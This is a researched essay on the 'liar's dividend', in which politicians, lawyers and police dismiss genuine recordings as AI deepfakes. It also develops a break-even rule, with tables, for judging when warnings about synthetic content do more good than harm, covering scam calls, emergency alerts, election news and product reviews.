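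In one experiment, claiming misinformation won more support than apologizing (by 0.10 standard deviations), while a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation did not. But the difference between the two kinds of denial was only 0.06 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.167). Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may benefit no more today than they always have.

A single false denial did not lower trust in the media compared with no response, though only 23% to 33% of people in the control groups trusted the media to begin with. In another experiment, fact-checking the denial could eliminate the politician's gain. Outside a survey, a fact-check has to reach the people who heard the denial, and the correction about Netanyahu's fingers largely failed to do so.

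### A window, a boat and a school

On 2 September 2025, officials in two countries dismissed videos as AI-generated. One showed someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window of the White House. The press office had told reporters it showed a contractor doing maintenance while the president was away. According to Newsday (2025), Donald Trump told reporters that the video had to be fake, because the windows were sealed and weighed about 600 pounds each.

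Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the clip and found that the shadows, including the one cast by the falling bag, were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally. He found no watermark of the kind that some AI tools insert. Trump's denial had little chance of succeeding because his own staff had already explained the video, and the press reported both accounts together. He may not have been lying, since Michelle Obama also once complained that the White House windows didn't open. But he saw how useful the excuse could be, and said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI".

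The other video showed a US military strike on a boat in the southern Caribbean. Trump said the boat was carrying drugs and that the attack had killed 11 people. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, accused the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, of using an AI-generated video, according to MercoPress' *Caracas claims video of exploding boat was AI-created* (2025). Ñáñez admitted he wasn't certain, and his evidence was an assessment he attributed to Google's chatbot Gemini. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about a video, as Grok's mistake about Netanyahu showed a few months later.

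Reuters ran the footage through a detection tool and found no evidence of manipulation in what it called an initial check, according to a notice carried by Atlas News' *X006-VENEZUELA ATAQUE LANCHA ESTADOS UNIDOS* (2025). The Trinidadian outlet Guardian Media then reported that relatives and friends had identified some of the dead. It also quoted Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert, who said software might never settle the matter because someone could run a real video through an AI tool, and a detector would then flag the result as AI-generated.

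The denial did not last. According to Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*, a Venezuelan minister later argued that the men on the boat were not members of a narco-terrorist gang, which makes sense as an objection only if the strike took place.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack killed at least 121 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"*. Trump at first blamed Iran. On 14 July, Fox News reporter Trey Yingst asked him about images from the site that appeared to show fragments of American Tomahawk missiles, and whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump agreed that it could, but added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated".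 The full exchange is in Senate Democrats' *Trey Yingst Interviews President Trump at the White House* (2026). Earlier in the interview, Trump had said that much of the footage of crowds in Iran's streets was AI-generated too, and asked, "Who would know?"

Besides the images of fragments, evidence for an American strike includes a video of a missile hitting a building, which Frankel described for the Associated Press. The agency matched the flat roof, power lines and vehicles in the video to satellite images and determined that it was filmed from a site next to the school, with smoke already rising from the school's direction. Trevor Ball, of the investigative group Bellingcat, identified the missile as a Tomahawk. In *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls' school*, which checked Trump's earlier claim, Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) pointed out that the United States was the only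 country in the war that had Tomahawks.

Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, later worked out the sequence of events with Sky News. Samaneh Moafi, its assistant director of research, told Democracy Now! that the first missile landed 130 metres from the school and another hit the school 10 seconds later. More missiles struck the area while families and rescuers were at the site, and the Tomahawk is visible in footage of that later wave. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal investigations also held the United States responsible.

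Trump's remark doesn't seem to have changed how news organisations described the strike. Nobody appears to have polled the public about it, so its effect on what people believe is unknown. The remark may also have made it easier for the administration to keep delaying a full account, but it can't have caused the delay, which began before Trump mentioned AI. The administration had still given no full account after four months, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the Pentagon's review was still unreleased in September.

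Trump claimed only that the images might be fake, so proof that they are real would not show that he had lied. Goldstein and Lohn distinguish direct claims that a recording is AI-generated from indirect ones that raise general doubt, and they expect politicians to use the indirect kind if outright denials become too risky. They also note that politicians can leave the denial to staff or anonymous supporters, whose lies hurt the politician less if exposed, though fewer people may listen to them.

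### The same argument in court

When someone claims in court that evidence is fake, a judge or jury has to decide whether to accept the claim. Goldstein and Lohn mention Guy Reffitt, whom prosecutors charged with bringing a handgun to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer claimed that the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked. But Reffitt's son had secretly recorded him talking about the riot, and testified against him at the trial. The jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022.

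Tesla's lawyers made a more general argument in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The dead man's family wanted to use Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars, and the company objected that the remarks could be deepfakes. In 2023, the judge called this position "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person disown public statements. Tesla settled the case the following year, so no jury considered the argument.

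False denials are probably harder to sustain in court than in an interview. American rules of evidence already require whoever offers a recording to produce enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, often through a witness the other side can question. A party with a genuine recording may still have to pay an expert to authenticate it if the other side calls it a deepfake, which a large company can afford more easily than a family suing it.

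### When police made the mistake

A person can also call a real recording fake without having anything to hide. In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused a woman of making deepfakes to harass girls on her daughter's cheerleading team. One of the alleged deepfakes was a video of a girl vaping. The police had concluded it was fake, and news organisations around the world repeated the accusation.

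Specialists in synthetic video who looked at the vaping clip doubted it was a deepfake, partly because an amateur would have found such a video very hard to make at the time. By May 2021 prosecutors had conceded that they couldn't prove the clip was a deepfake. A jury convicted the woman of harassment in 2022 over anonymous messages she had sent, but the deepfake allegation was no longer part of the case.

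The police had heard about deepfakes, received a complaint that fitted the idea, and seem to have relied on their own impression of the video. They had no political reason to doubt it. Their distrust led them to reject a true recording and to believe, wrongly, that a particular woman had forged it.

The consequences can be greater when the doubters are armed. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation in Gabon that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur an unsuccessful military coup. The doubt harmed the person in the recording, as it did with Netanyahu.

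### How much a recording proves by itself

Philosophers disagree about how much people would lose if they stopped trusting recordings. Don Fallis argued in a 2021 paper that how much information a video carries depends on how much more likely it is to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes make videos of events that never happened more likely, so viewers learn less from every video, including the real ones.

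Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician made a certain remark in private. If he did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will surface. The table shows what she should believe after seeing such a video, by Bayes' rule.

| | Chance of a video if he said it | Chance of a video if he didn't | Viewer's belief that he said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 50% | 1% | 85% |
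| Fakes are common | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Fakes are common, but a newsroom stops nine in ten | 50% | 1% | 85% |

When fakes are common, the same genuine video no longer persuades the viewer, although she reasons correctly. The politician gets his dividend even if he says nothing. His denial, if he makes one, should hardly change her belief, because guilty and innocent politicians would both deny the remark. If innocent politicians always deny it and guilty ones do so 80% of the time, an 85% belief that he made the remark falls only to 82%. A larger drop would mean that the denial had made her think fakes were more common, or that she trusted the politician more than she should.

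Regina Rini made a different argument in a 2020 paper. She describes recordings as a backstop for testimony, meaning what people tell each other about events. A recording can correct a false account, and the possibility that one exists gives witnesses a reason to be honest and careful. If anyone can dismiss a recording as fake, witnesses have less reason to be careful, even in the many cases where no recording exists. The loss would then be larger than the number of rejected videos suggests, but very hard to measure.

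Critics reply that recordings never had this power on their own. Keith Raymond Harris argued in 2021 that a video's power to persuade comes partly from its source, so viewers can protect themselves by trusting the right sources. Joshua Habgood-Coote added in 2023 that people have manipulated photographs since photography began, and that social norms about making and publishing pictures kept them useful. The last row of the table fits this view, since stopping nine fakes in ten restores the video's full value in that example. A newsroom would have to stop a larger share if fakes were even more common.

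But a newsroom restores that value only for viewers who trust it. Rini argued that a recording could settle a dispute between people who didn't trust each other's sources, or expose a trusted source that was lying. If people believe a recording only when they trust the institution vouching for it, it can't do either.

The authenticated cases suggest that comparing independent sources can help people recognise real recordings, an answer that neither side emphasises. Investigators established what happened at Minab by comparing footage from different people with satellite images and with what experts knew about the missile. In the example with common fakes, one video raises the viewer's belief from 10% to 36%, while two independent videos would raise it to 74% and three to 93%. A forger could make three videos as easily as one, so the videos have to come from people who could not have coordinated.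 Such videos are likely to exist for an explosion in a city but unlikely for a remark in a private room, where one phone may hold the only recording. The liar's dividend should therefore be largest for private misconduct.

Ferrara (2026) takes the pessimistic argument furthest in *The Generative AI Paradox*. He argues that as synthetic content becomes common and hard to distinguish from real content, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. People would then have to spend more to establish what happened, which he calls an "epistemic tax", and only those who can pay would be able to verify evidence. He expects corrections to take hold more slowly, and more strategic denials around prominent events.

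"Altogether" is too strong if the discount is meant to be rational. In the table, a video more than triples the viewer's belief that the politician made the remark, even when fakes are common. She should ignore the video completely only if it were equally likely to appear whether or not the politician had made the remark. People who can't check anything might still find it simpler to ignore all videos than to weigh each one, which could be reasonable for videos that don't matter much to them. Ferrara offers little evidence that this is happening. His five types of documented case all involve malicious software or fabrications that deceived people, such as a fraudulent video meeting and fake receipts. None involves people rejecting a real recording.

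His remedy is close to the critics' position. He wants institutions to judge a recording by how it was made and transmitted, not how it looks, but warns that people without lawyers, specialist tools or verified identities could struggle to meet this standard. According to a summary in Tech Policy Press, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci expects ordinary people to need ways to disprove false claims about themselves, and worries that this will encourage more surveillance. *Deep Fakes* similarly predicted that companies would sell alibis by recording their customers' whole lives.

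### How common the mistake is, and whether AI causes it

These cases are good evidence that people reject real recordings as fakes, and that politicians and lawyers try to exploit the possibility, but they can't show how often either happens. Researchers can recognise a false denial only after somebody has established that the recording is real. If a denial succeeds completely, the recording is classed as fake or unresolved, and nobody counts the denial as false. According to Goldstein and Lohn, an Indian politician insisted in 2023 that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-generated, and research teams agreed only that at least one of the clips was authentic.

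The known cases therefore understate the number of successful denials. They also overrepresent famous people, because journalists will authenticate a video of a president but rarely one of a dispute between neighbours. Estimating how often denials work would require a list of damaging recordings that includes those nobody challenged and those nobody could verify.

It is just as hard to show that AI caused the disbelief. In 2017, when hardly anyone had heard of deepfakes, Spain's foreign minister dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes". Trump apologised within hours for the 2016 *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted of groping women, but reportedly suggested a year later that it wasn't authentic. Supporters who want to disbelieve a recording may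 accept any excuse, whether or not it involves AI.

The experiments weaken this objection but don't rule it out. Voters from the opposing party also became more favourable after a false denial, which loyalty can't explain. The warning above the Romney clip raised doubt among randomly chosen viewers, so hearing about deepfakes can cause some disbelief by itself. But the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of fakes, between a plain denial and a claim of misinformation, found no clear difference, and it used only written scandals. Repeating it with video, where a politician either says "I never said that" or blames AI, would better test whether deepfakes have given liars a new advantage.

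## When lost true beliefs outweigh prevented false ones

Dismissing a real video of a missile strike does more harm than dismissing a real video of a coffee shop. Comparing the harm from distrust with the harm from fakes therefore requires knowing how harmful each mistake is, not just how many there are. The earlier example of a reader with 100 videos treated dismissing a real video and believing a fake one as equally harmful. On that basis, a scare that left her discernment unchanged did net harm unless at least half of the videos were fake. That threshold can change a lot if one mistake is more harmful than the other.

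### The break-even rule

Suppose a share *p* of the items a person sees is false, and a scare about fakes lowers her acceptance of false items by *a* and of true items by *b*. Let *F* be the harm to her of believing a false item rather than rejecting it, and *T* the harm of rejecting a true item rather than accepting it.

For each item she meets, the scare saves her *p* × *a* × *F* on average, because the item has to be false and she has to be someone who would otherwise have believed it. By the same reasoning it costs her (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*. The scare helps only if

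*p* × *a* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*.

Rearranging this gives the cost ratio that a scare needs:

*F* / *T* > [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*b* / *a*].

The first bracket is the number of true items per false item, which is 19 when 5% of items are false. The second measures how much the scare affects true items compared with false ones.

In experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, a warning about deepfakes above a video raised the share of viewers who called a deepfake fake by 11.2 percentage points, a rough value for *a*. It raised the share who called a genuine clip of Mitt Romney fake by 10.4 points, a rough value for *b*, so *b*/*a* is about 0.93. If 5% of items are false, believing a false item must be about 18 times as harmful as rejecting a true one for the warning to do more good than harm. The ratio of harms must be about 92 if 1% of items are false, and 0.93 if half are.

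These numbers are an illustration, because the two percentages come from separate experiments with different politicians. They also change a lot depending on how the same data are read. If we include viewers who stopped accepting a video as real without calling it fake, the warning cut acceptance of the deepfake by 18.0 points and of the Romney clip by only 5.1, which makes the warning look much better. The warning looks worse if we use only the average ratings from the first experiment, which rose by 0.50 points for the deepfake and 0.73 for the original video.

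| Share of items that are false | Cost ratio needed, counting viewers who called the video fake | Counting all who stopped accepting it as real | Using average ratings from the first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 28 | 145 |
| 5% | 18 | 5.4 | 28 |
| 10% | 8.4 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 25% | 2.8 | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.5 |

The middle column probably makes the warning look better than it should. Only 30% of unwarned viewers firmly accepted the Romney clip as real, against 44% for the deepfake, so the warning had less belief in the Romney clip to reduce. The last column is the fairest comparison because it uses two versions of the same speech, but it counts a small shift in a rating as a fraction of a rejected video.

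Better messages need much lower ratios. If 5% of claims are false, the fact-check that named its source in the American part of Hoes and colleagues' experiment does good overall when believing a false claim is at least about 6 times as harmful as doubting a true one. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation needs a ratio of about 18, the same as the deepfake warning. The lessons in recognising AI images left trust in real images intact, so *b* was close to zero and, ignoring the time they take, the lessons pass the test at any base rate.

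The rule leaves out harm to people who never heard about the scare. If honest producers lose income or go out of business, *T* should include some of that loss.

### How much false content people meet

Most of the disagreement about scares is about *p* and *F*. Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) brought together Sander van der Linden, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Hugo Mercier, one of the three researchers behind the simulation in which 5% of news was unreliable. They have different views on how common false information is and how much it affects people.

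That 5% is a share of news from whole outlets. For the *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback and its partners judged individual posts. They collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, mostly by searching for terms related to the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They then drew 500 posts per platform in each country for professional fact-checkers to classify. A post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000.

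The table shows the share of posts that were false or misleading. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* also gives the share of those posts that contained AI-generated images or video. The third column is the product of these two shares. The last two columns apply the ratio of 0.93 from the deepfake warning.

| Platform | False posts | False posts with AI content | Cost ratio needed, all false posts | Cost ratio needed, AI fakes only |
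|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 6% | 2.8 | 15 |
| Facebook | 15% | 1% | 5.3 | about 90 |
| YouTube | 12% | 2.3% | 6.6 | 39 |
| X | 11% | 0.5% | 7.8 | about 200 |
| Instagram | 8% | 0.2% | 11 | about 460 |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found | 92 | – |

A warning about deepfakes doesn't directly protect people from videos of real people lying, so the last column is the stricter test for it. If the warning also makes people doubt other false videos, the required ratio is between those in the two columns.

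The percentages in the table are probably higher than those for a whole feed, because half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of false claims and the researchers removed posts about sport, celebrities and other subjects outside public affairs. But the denominator also includes opinions and personal stories that fact-checkers could neither confirm nor refute, which lowers the percentages. Among posts classified as credible or false, the published shares imply that about 44% were false on TikTok, a third on YouTube and 23% on X, but under 2% on LinkedIn. For these five topics on TikTok, the benefits and harms of a scare could nearly balance if believing a false claim and rejecting a true one were equally harmful.

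The choice of search terms also makes the estimates less certain than they look. Science Feedback's range for TikTok, 22.6% to 27.5%, covers sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, analysed the project's earlier data from spring 2025 and found that the choice of search terms can add more uncertainty than sampling does.

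Synthetic content is far more common than false content. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's detection tool flagged 18% of the 43 million social media posts it had scanned since mid-July as AI-generated, including 42% of those on LinkedIn. Science Feedback's figure for false posts on LinkedIn is 1%. The two measurements cover different posts and periods, and GPTZero sells AI detection, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Presumably, many LinkedIn users have chatbots write true posts about their work.

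Similarly, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study of 10,742 videos by Kapwing, a maker of video-editing software, which classed 59% of what TikTok showed new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. New accounts have no viewing history, so established users may see a different mix, and junk doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. A warning that quotes a figure like 59% without distinguishing junk from false content can lead people to use it as their estimate of how much is false, which would be wrong by a factor of two or more.

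Search terms can affect how much misinformation people see more than the platform does. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, found possible misinformation in 54.1% of the relevant results, and 63.8% of the top five, when the searcher had noticed symptoms and used alternative-medicine vocabulary. With explicitly clinical vocabulary the share was 6.3% to 7.1%, except for one query, "evidence-based breast cancer recovery", which returned 27.3%. A public campaign reaches both groups. By the break-even rule, a scare helps the first group if believing a false post does more than 0.79 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. For the second group, believing a false post has to do 12 to 14 times as much harm.

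Searches also return many realistic synthetic images. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports synthetic images in about a quarter of the top 30 TikTok results in Spain, Germany and Poland, and in about 5% of those on Instagram. Over 80% of the synthetic images on the two platforms were photorealistic.

Fact-checkers' counts help estimate how many falsehoods involve AI, though they can't supply *p* because they contain almost no true items. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, counted 1,525 fact-checks by its members in September 2026. According to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), 235 of them, or 15%, concerned something created or manipulated with AI. That share is in the range Science Feedback found, and it means that about five in six of the falsehoods checked did not involve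 AI.

### Small gains in accepting reliable news

The simulation by Acerbi and colleagues in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* amounts to the same rule, with both mistakes treated as equally bad. By its formula, a scare that stopped everyone from believing any unreliable news would still do net harm if it lowered acceptance of reliable news by more than 1.6 points.

The researchers tested how far this depends on their assumptions. When people accepted 90% of misinformation instead of 30%, wiping out that belief was worth as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by about 4 points. When 10% of news was unreliable, raising acceptance of reliable news by 3 points was still worth more than wiping out belief in unreliable news. If a quarter of items are false, as on TikTok for the five topics, the same formula gives a value of 10 points for wiping out belief in them,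 though the researchers didn't do this calculation. The conclusion that reliable news deserves most of the effort therefore holds for people who get their news from outlets, but is much weaker for people who get it from short videos.

Acerbi and colleagues also modeled ways that misinformation could do harm beyond the false item itself. In one version of the model, accepting a false item made people reject more reliable ones afterwards, and accepting a reliable item made them reject more false ones. Even when the first effect was 100 times as strong as the second, people still accepted reliable items more often than false ones, and a one-point gain in accepting reliable news still did more good than eliminating belief in misinformation. In another version, items that people accepted became more common. Misinformation took over only when this feedback was 100 times as strong for false items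 as for reliable ones, which the researchers consider highly unrealistic.

Recent data suggest that false items have a large advantage, though smaller than that. Science Feedback found that, relative to their number of followers, accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods got about 10 times as many interactions per post as credible accounts on X and 11 times as many on YouTube. Interactions are only a rough stand-in for the feedback in the model, since people also comment on posts they don't believe.

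Studies from several countries support the low starting figure for news outlets. Those collected by Acerbi and colleagues found that misinformation made up 0.7% to 6% of online news in the United States, 4% to 5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in the United Kingdom. All of these studies classify stories by outlet, so they count a true story from an unreliable outlet as misinformation and a false story from a reliable outlet as reliable.

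### Rare fakes with very large costs

A few very harmful fakes can determine whether the deepfake warning is justified. Suppose that 999 fakes in 1,000 do 1 unit of harm to whoever believes them and the last one does 10,000. The average harm is then about 11 units, which isn't enough to justify the warning when 5% of items are false. If two fakes in 1,000 are that harmful, the average is about 21, which is enough. Nobody can estimate the number of such fakes from a survey of ordinary posts.

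In early 2024 Hong Kong police described one such fake, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video meeting where every other participant was a deepfake. The employee had at first suspected the message that led to the meeting, but seeing familiar faces removed the doubt. *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that misinformation can also do serious harm to people's health.

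Acerbi and colleagues have two replies to the argument from rare disasters. The first is that each false item could have a true one that counters it, so a very harmful falsehood implies a very valuable truth. This works well for a false claim that a vaccine kills, because believing the true claim that it is safe does as much good as believing the false one does harm. It doesn't work for fraud, such as when a caller pretends to be someone's boss and asks for a money transfer, because the victim would have been fine doing nothing and didn't need to believe a true message instead.

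Their second reply is that misinformation that looks extremely damaging, including political fake news and false claims about COVID-19, mostly seems to have minimal effects. This describes typical items, so a few could still do great harm.

To be defensible on these grounds, a scare must also work on the most harmful fakes. If it makes people doubt odd videos from strangers but not the cloned voice of someone they know, then *a* is close to zero where *F* is largest, and the warning's average effect overstates its benefit. None of the experiments on general warnings used a fake that asked people for money.

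Most true videos are worth little to the person who sees them, but a few, such as footage of a flood upstream, are worth a great deal. The values averaged in *T* therefore have a long tail too, which makes it hard to say in general which mistake is worse.

### Doubt that leads to a check

Under the rule so far, a person who doubts a true item loses all of its value, *T*. If she checks it and finds that it is true, she loses only the time spent checking. Suppose a share *s* of the people made doubtful by a scare check the item, the time this takes is worth *c*, and checking always gives the right answer. The average loss from doubting a true item is then (1 − *s*) × *T* + *s* × *c*.

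When 5% of items are false and nobody checks them, a scare does more good than harm only if believing a false item is more than 18 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. If half of the doubters check, and checking is a tenth as harmful as wrongly rejecting a true item, that ratio falls to about 10. If nine in ten check, it falls to about 3.4. Both figures include the burden of checking the fakes. Checking therefore does more to make a scare worthwhile than any plausible improvement in its wording, except teaching people to recognise fakes.

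It is unclear whether a scare makes people check. With the Romney clip, the warning reduced the share of viewers who were undecided and raised the share who called the clip fake, which is discouraging because checking makes sense when people are undecided. For the deepfake, however, the share of undecided viewers rose by nearly seven points. Participants in these experiments couldn't check anything, so the results don't establish what people would do at home. In the model by Cisternas and Vásquez, a warning that exaggerates the number of fakes can even stop people from checking, because they expect to find nothing worth having.

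### Harm that disbelief doesn't prevent

The rule also assumes that a person who rejects a fake escapes its harm. Michael Hameleers and his colleagues found that disbelieved deepfakes still hurt politicians, which suggests otherwise. In their 2021 experiment, they questioned over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week. As Petrova describes it, some participants saw a genuine political speech and others saw a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants.

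Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but the deepfakes still damaged the politicians' reputations, most of all among people who had supported them. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the deepfakes but didn't undo the damage, and a media-literacy warning shown beforehand had almost no effect. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

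If disbelief prevents only half of the harm that a fake does, *F* in the rule halves and the cost ratio needed at a base rate of 5% doubles, from about 18 to 35. Disbelief might also remove only part of the value of a genuine recording, since a viewer who dismisses a real clip may still keep an impression of the speaker. But people who saw the warning above the Romney clip were 14 points less likely to know that he had ever supported access to abortion. If fakes still harm reputations when people disbelieve them, but real clips no longer inform anyone, a scare about political video looks worse than the simple rule implies.

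This argument has limits, because the remaining harm was temporary and the researchers measured feelings about a politician, not votes. Deepfakes may not be unusually harmful either. Washington University in St. Louis reports that in experiments by Barari and colleagues, they worsened attitudes to their target about as much as other fake news and ordinary attack advertisements did. In other settings, such as fraudulent calls, disbelief prevents nearly all the harm, because people who recognise the fraud don't send the money.

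### Scam calls, emergency alerts, election news and product reviews

The same scare about synthetic content can help a person in one part of life and harm them in another, because the consequences of mistakes and the chances to check information differ so much.

| | Cost of believing a fake | Cost of rejecting a true item | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam calls | Can be a person's savings | Small, if the person calls back | Quick and reliable |
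| Emergency alerts | A needless evacuation, some panic | Possibly death | Possible, but uses up time |
| Election news | A vote or opinion based on a falsehood | A vote or opinion missing a fact | Slow, and few people bother |
| Product reviews | A poor product | Usually a nearly equal second choice | Easy to try, hard to do well |

The case for a scare is strongest with scam calls. Suppose that falling for one costs $5,000, and that a person who doubts a call hangs up and rings back on a number she already has, which costs her about $2 of her time. If the scare raises her doubts about genuine and fraudulent calls equally, it does more good than harm when there is at least one fraudulent call for every 2,500 genuine ones. If she instead ignores calls she doubts, and a missed genuine call costs her $50, there must be at least one fraudulent call for every 100 genuine ones. Advice to call back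 therefore matters more than the alarm that comes with it. Calling back also helps when a scammer clones the voice of a relative in trouble, since she can usually reach the relative by phone.

Scams that sell false cures are harder to stop. Science Feedback found that health accounted for more than half of the AI-generated falsehoods on TikTok and YouTube, and that a growing number of them impersonate real doctors or invent new ones. EDMO's *Fake doctors, real scams* (2026) stresses that these scams exploit desperate people, who cling to anything that offers hope. A scare about synthetic content may do little to make these people reject false cures, and may do more to make other patients doubt a real doctor's video.

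With emergency alerts, ignoring a true message does more harm than believing a false one. If ignoring a true flood warning is 100 times as bad as leaving home for nothing, a scare about synthetic content that makes people doubt true and false warnings equally helps only if more than 99% of the warnings are false. False alarms also do harm. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile alert to phones across the state, and a correction took 38 minutes. But official alerts are rarely wrong, so a false alarm would have to be nearly as bad as the disaster itself to justify widespread doubt about them.

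Slowing down to check protects people from scammers, who invent urgency to prevent it, but it is dangerous in a real emergency. People who receive a warning tend to look for confirmation before they act, which disaster researchers call milling, and in a flash flood that delay can leave them too little time to escape.

Unlike official alerts, many disaster videos on social media are fake. EDMO lists AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet among the five false stories that spread most widely in Europe in September 2026. False videos of the volcano Anak Krakatau erupting also spread that month, and people had probably posted them to make money. Believing such videos does a viewer in Europe almost no harm. A person living below the volcano would be right to doubt such a video but wrong to doubt an alert from the authorities, and a general message that nobody can trust what they see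 applies to both.

As a starting point, the two mistakes can be treated as about equally harmful in election news, since believing a false scandal and dismissing a true one both mislead a voter about a candidate. The warning tested on the Romney clip would then help only if at least 48% of political videos were fake, or 22% on the reading most favourable to the warning. Rejecting true items also does particular harm in politics. Ternovski and colleagues recount that in January 2021 some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake. They also cite research in which people who knew little about the parties' positions, especially poorer people, found it harder to vote in line with their preferences.

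There are few measurements of how many political videos are fake. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes more than two dozen state laws on deepfakes during elections, most of which only require disclosure. But fakes can matter even if they are rare. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which assessed the risk of harm from 112 AI-generated items, includes a video that falsely showed a Conservative MP defecting to Reform UK. The video had only about 2,000 views but came up in Prime Minister's Questions. Most people who heard of it presumably heard that it was fake, so its main effect may have been to make people aware that such fakes exist.

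The public hardly needs more alarm about AI fakes. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Another alarming warning would probably do such people less good and less harm than the warnings in the 2020 experiments did.

R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, written before the 2024 US election, advised voters to watch for fakes about how to vote more than for misleading videos of candidates. A fake notice that a polling place has moved can keep someone from voting, but she can check it with the election office in a minute or two. As with a scam call, a warning that names the trick and the place to check should do more good than harm. A warning can't do the same for a false scandal on the eve of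 an election, because checking takes longer and, if Hameleers's results hold, the target's reputation suffers for some days even among people who recognize the fake.

Product reviews have the lowest stakes, and in the Amazon simulation mistrust by itself did shoppers little harm. The rule fits this setting only loosely, since shoppers discount all ratings a little instead of rejecting some outright. The rule also leaves out honest sellers, who lost far more from mistrust in that simulation than shoppers gained. Judging a campaign against fake reviews only by shoppers' losses would therefore miss most of the harm it might do.
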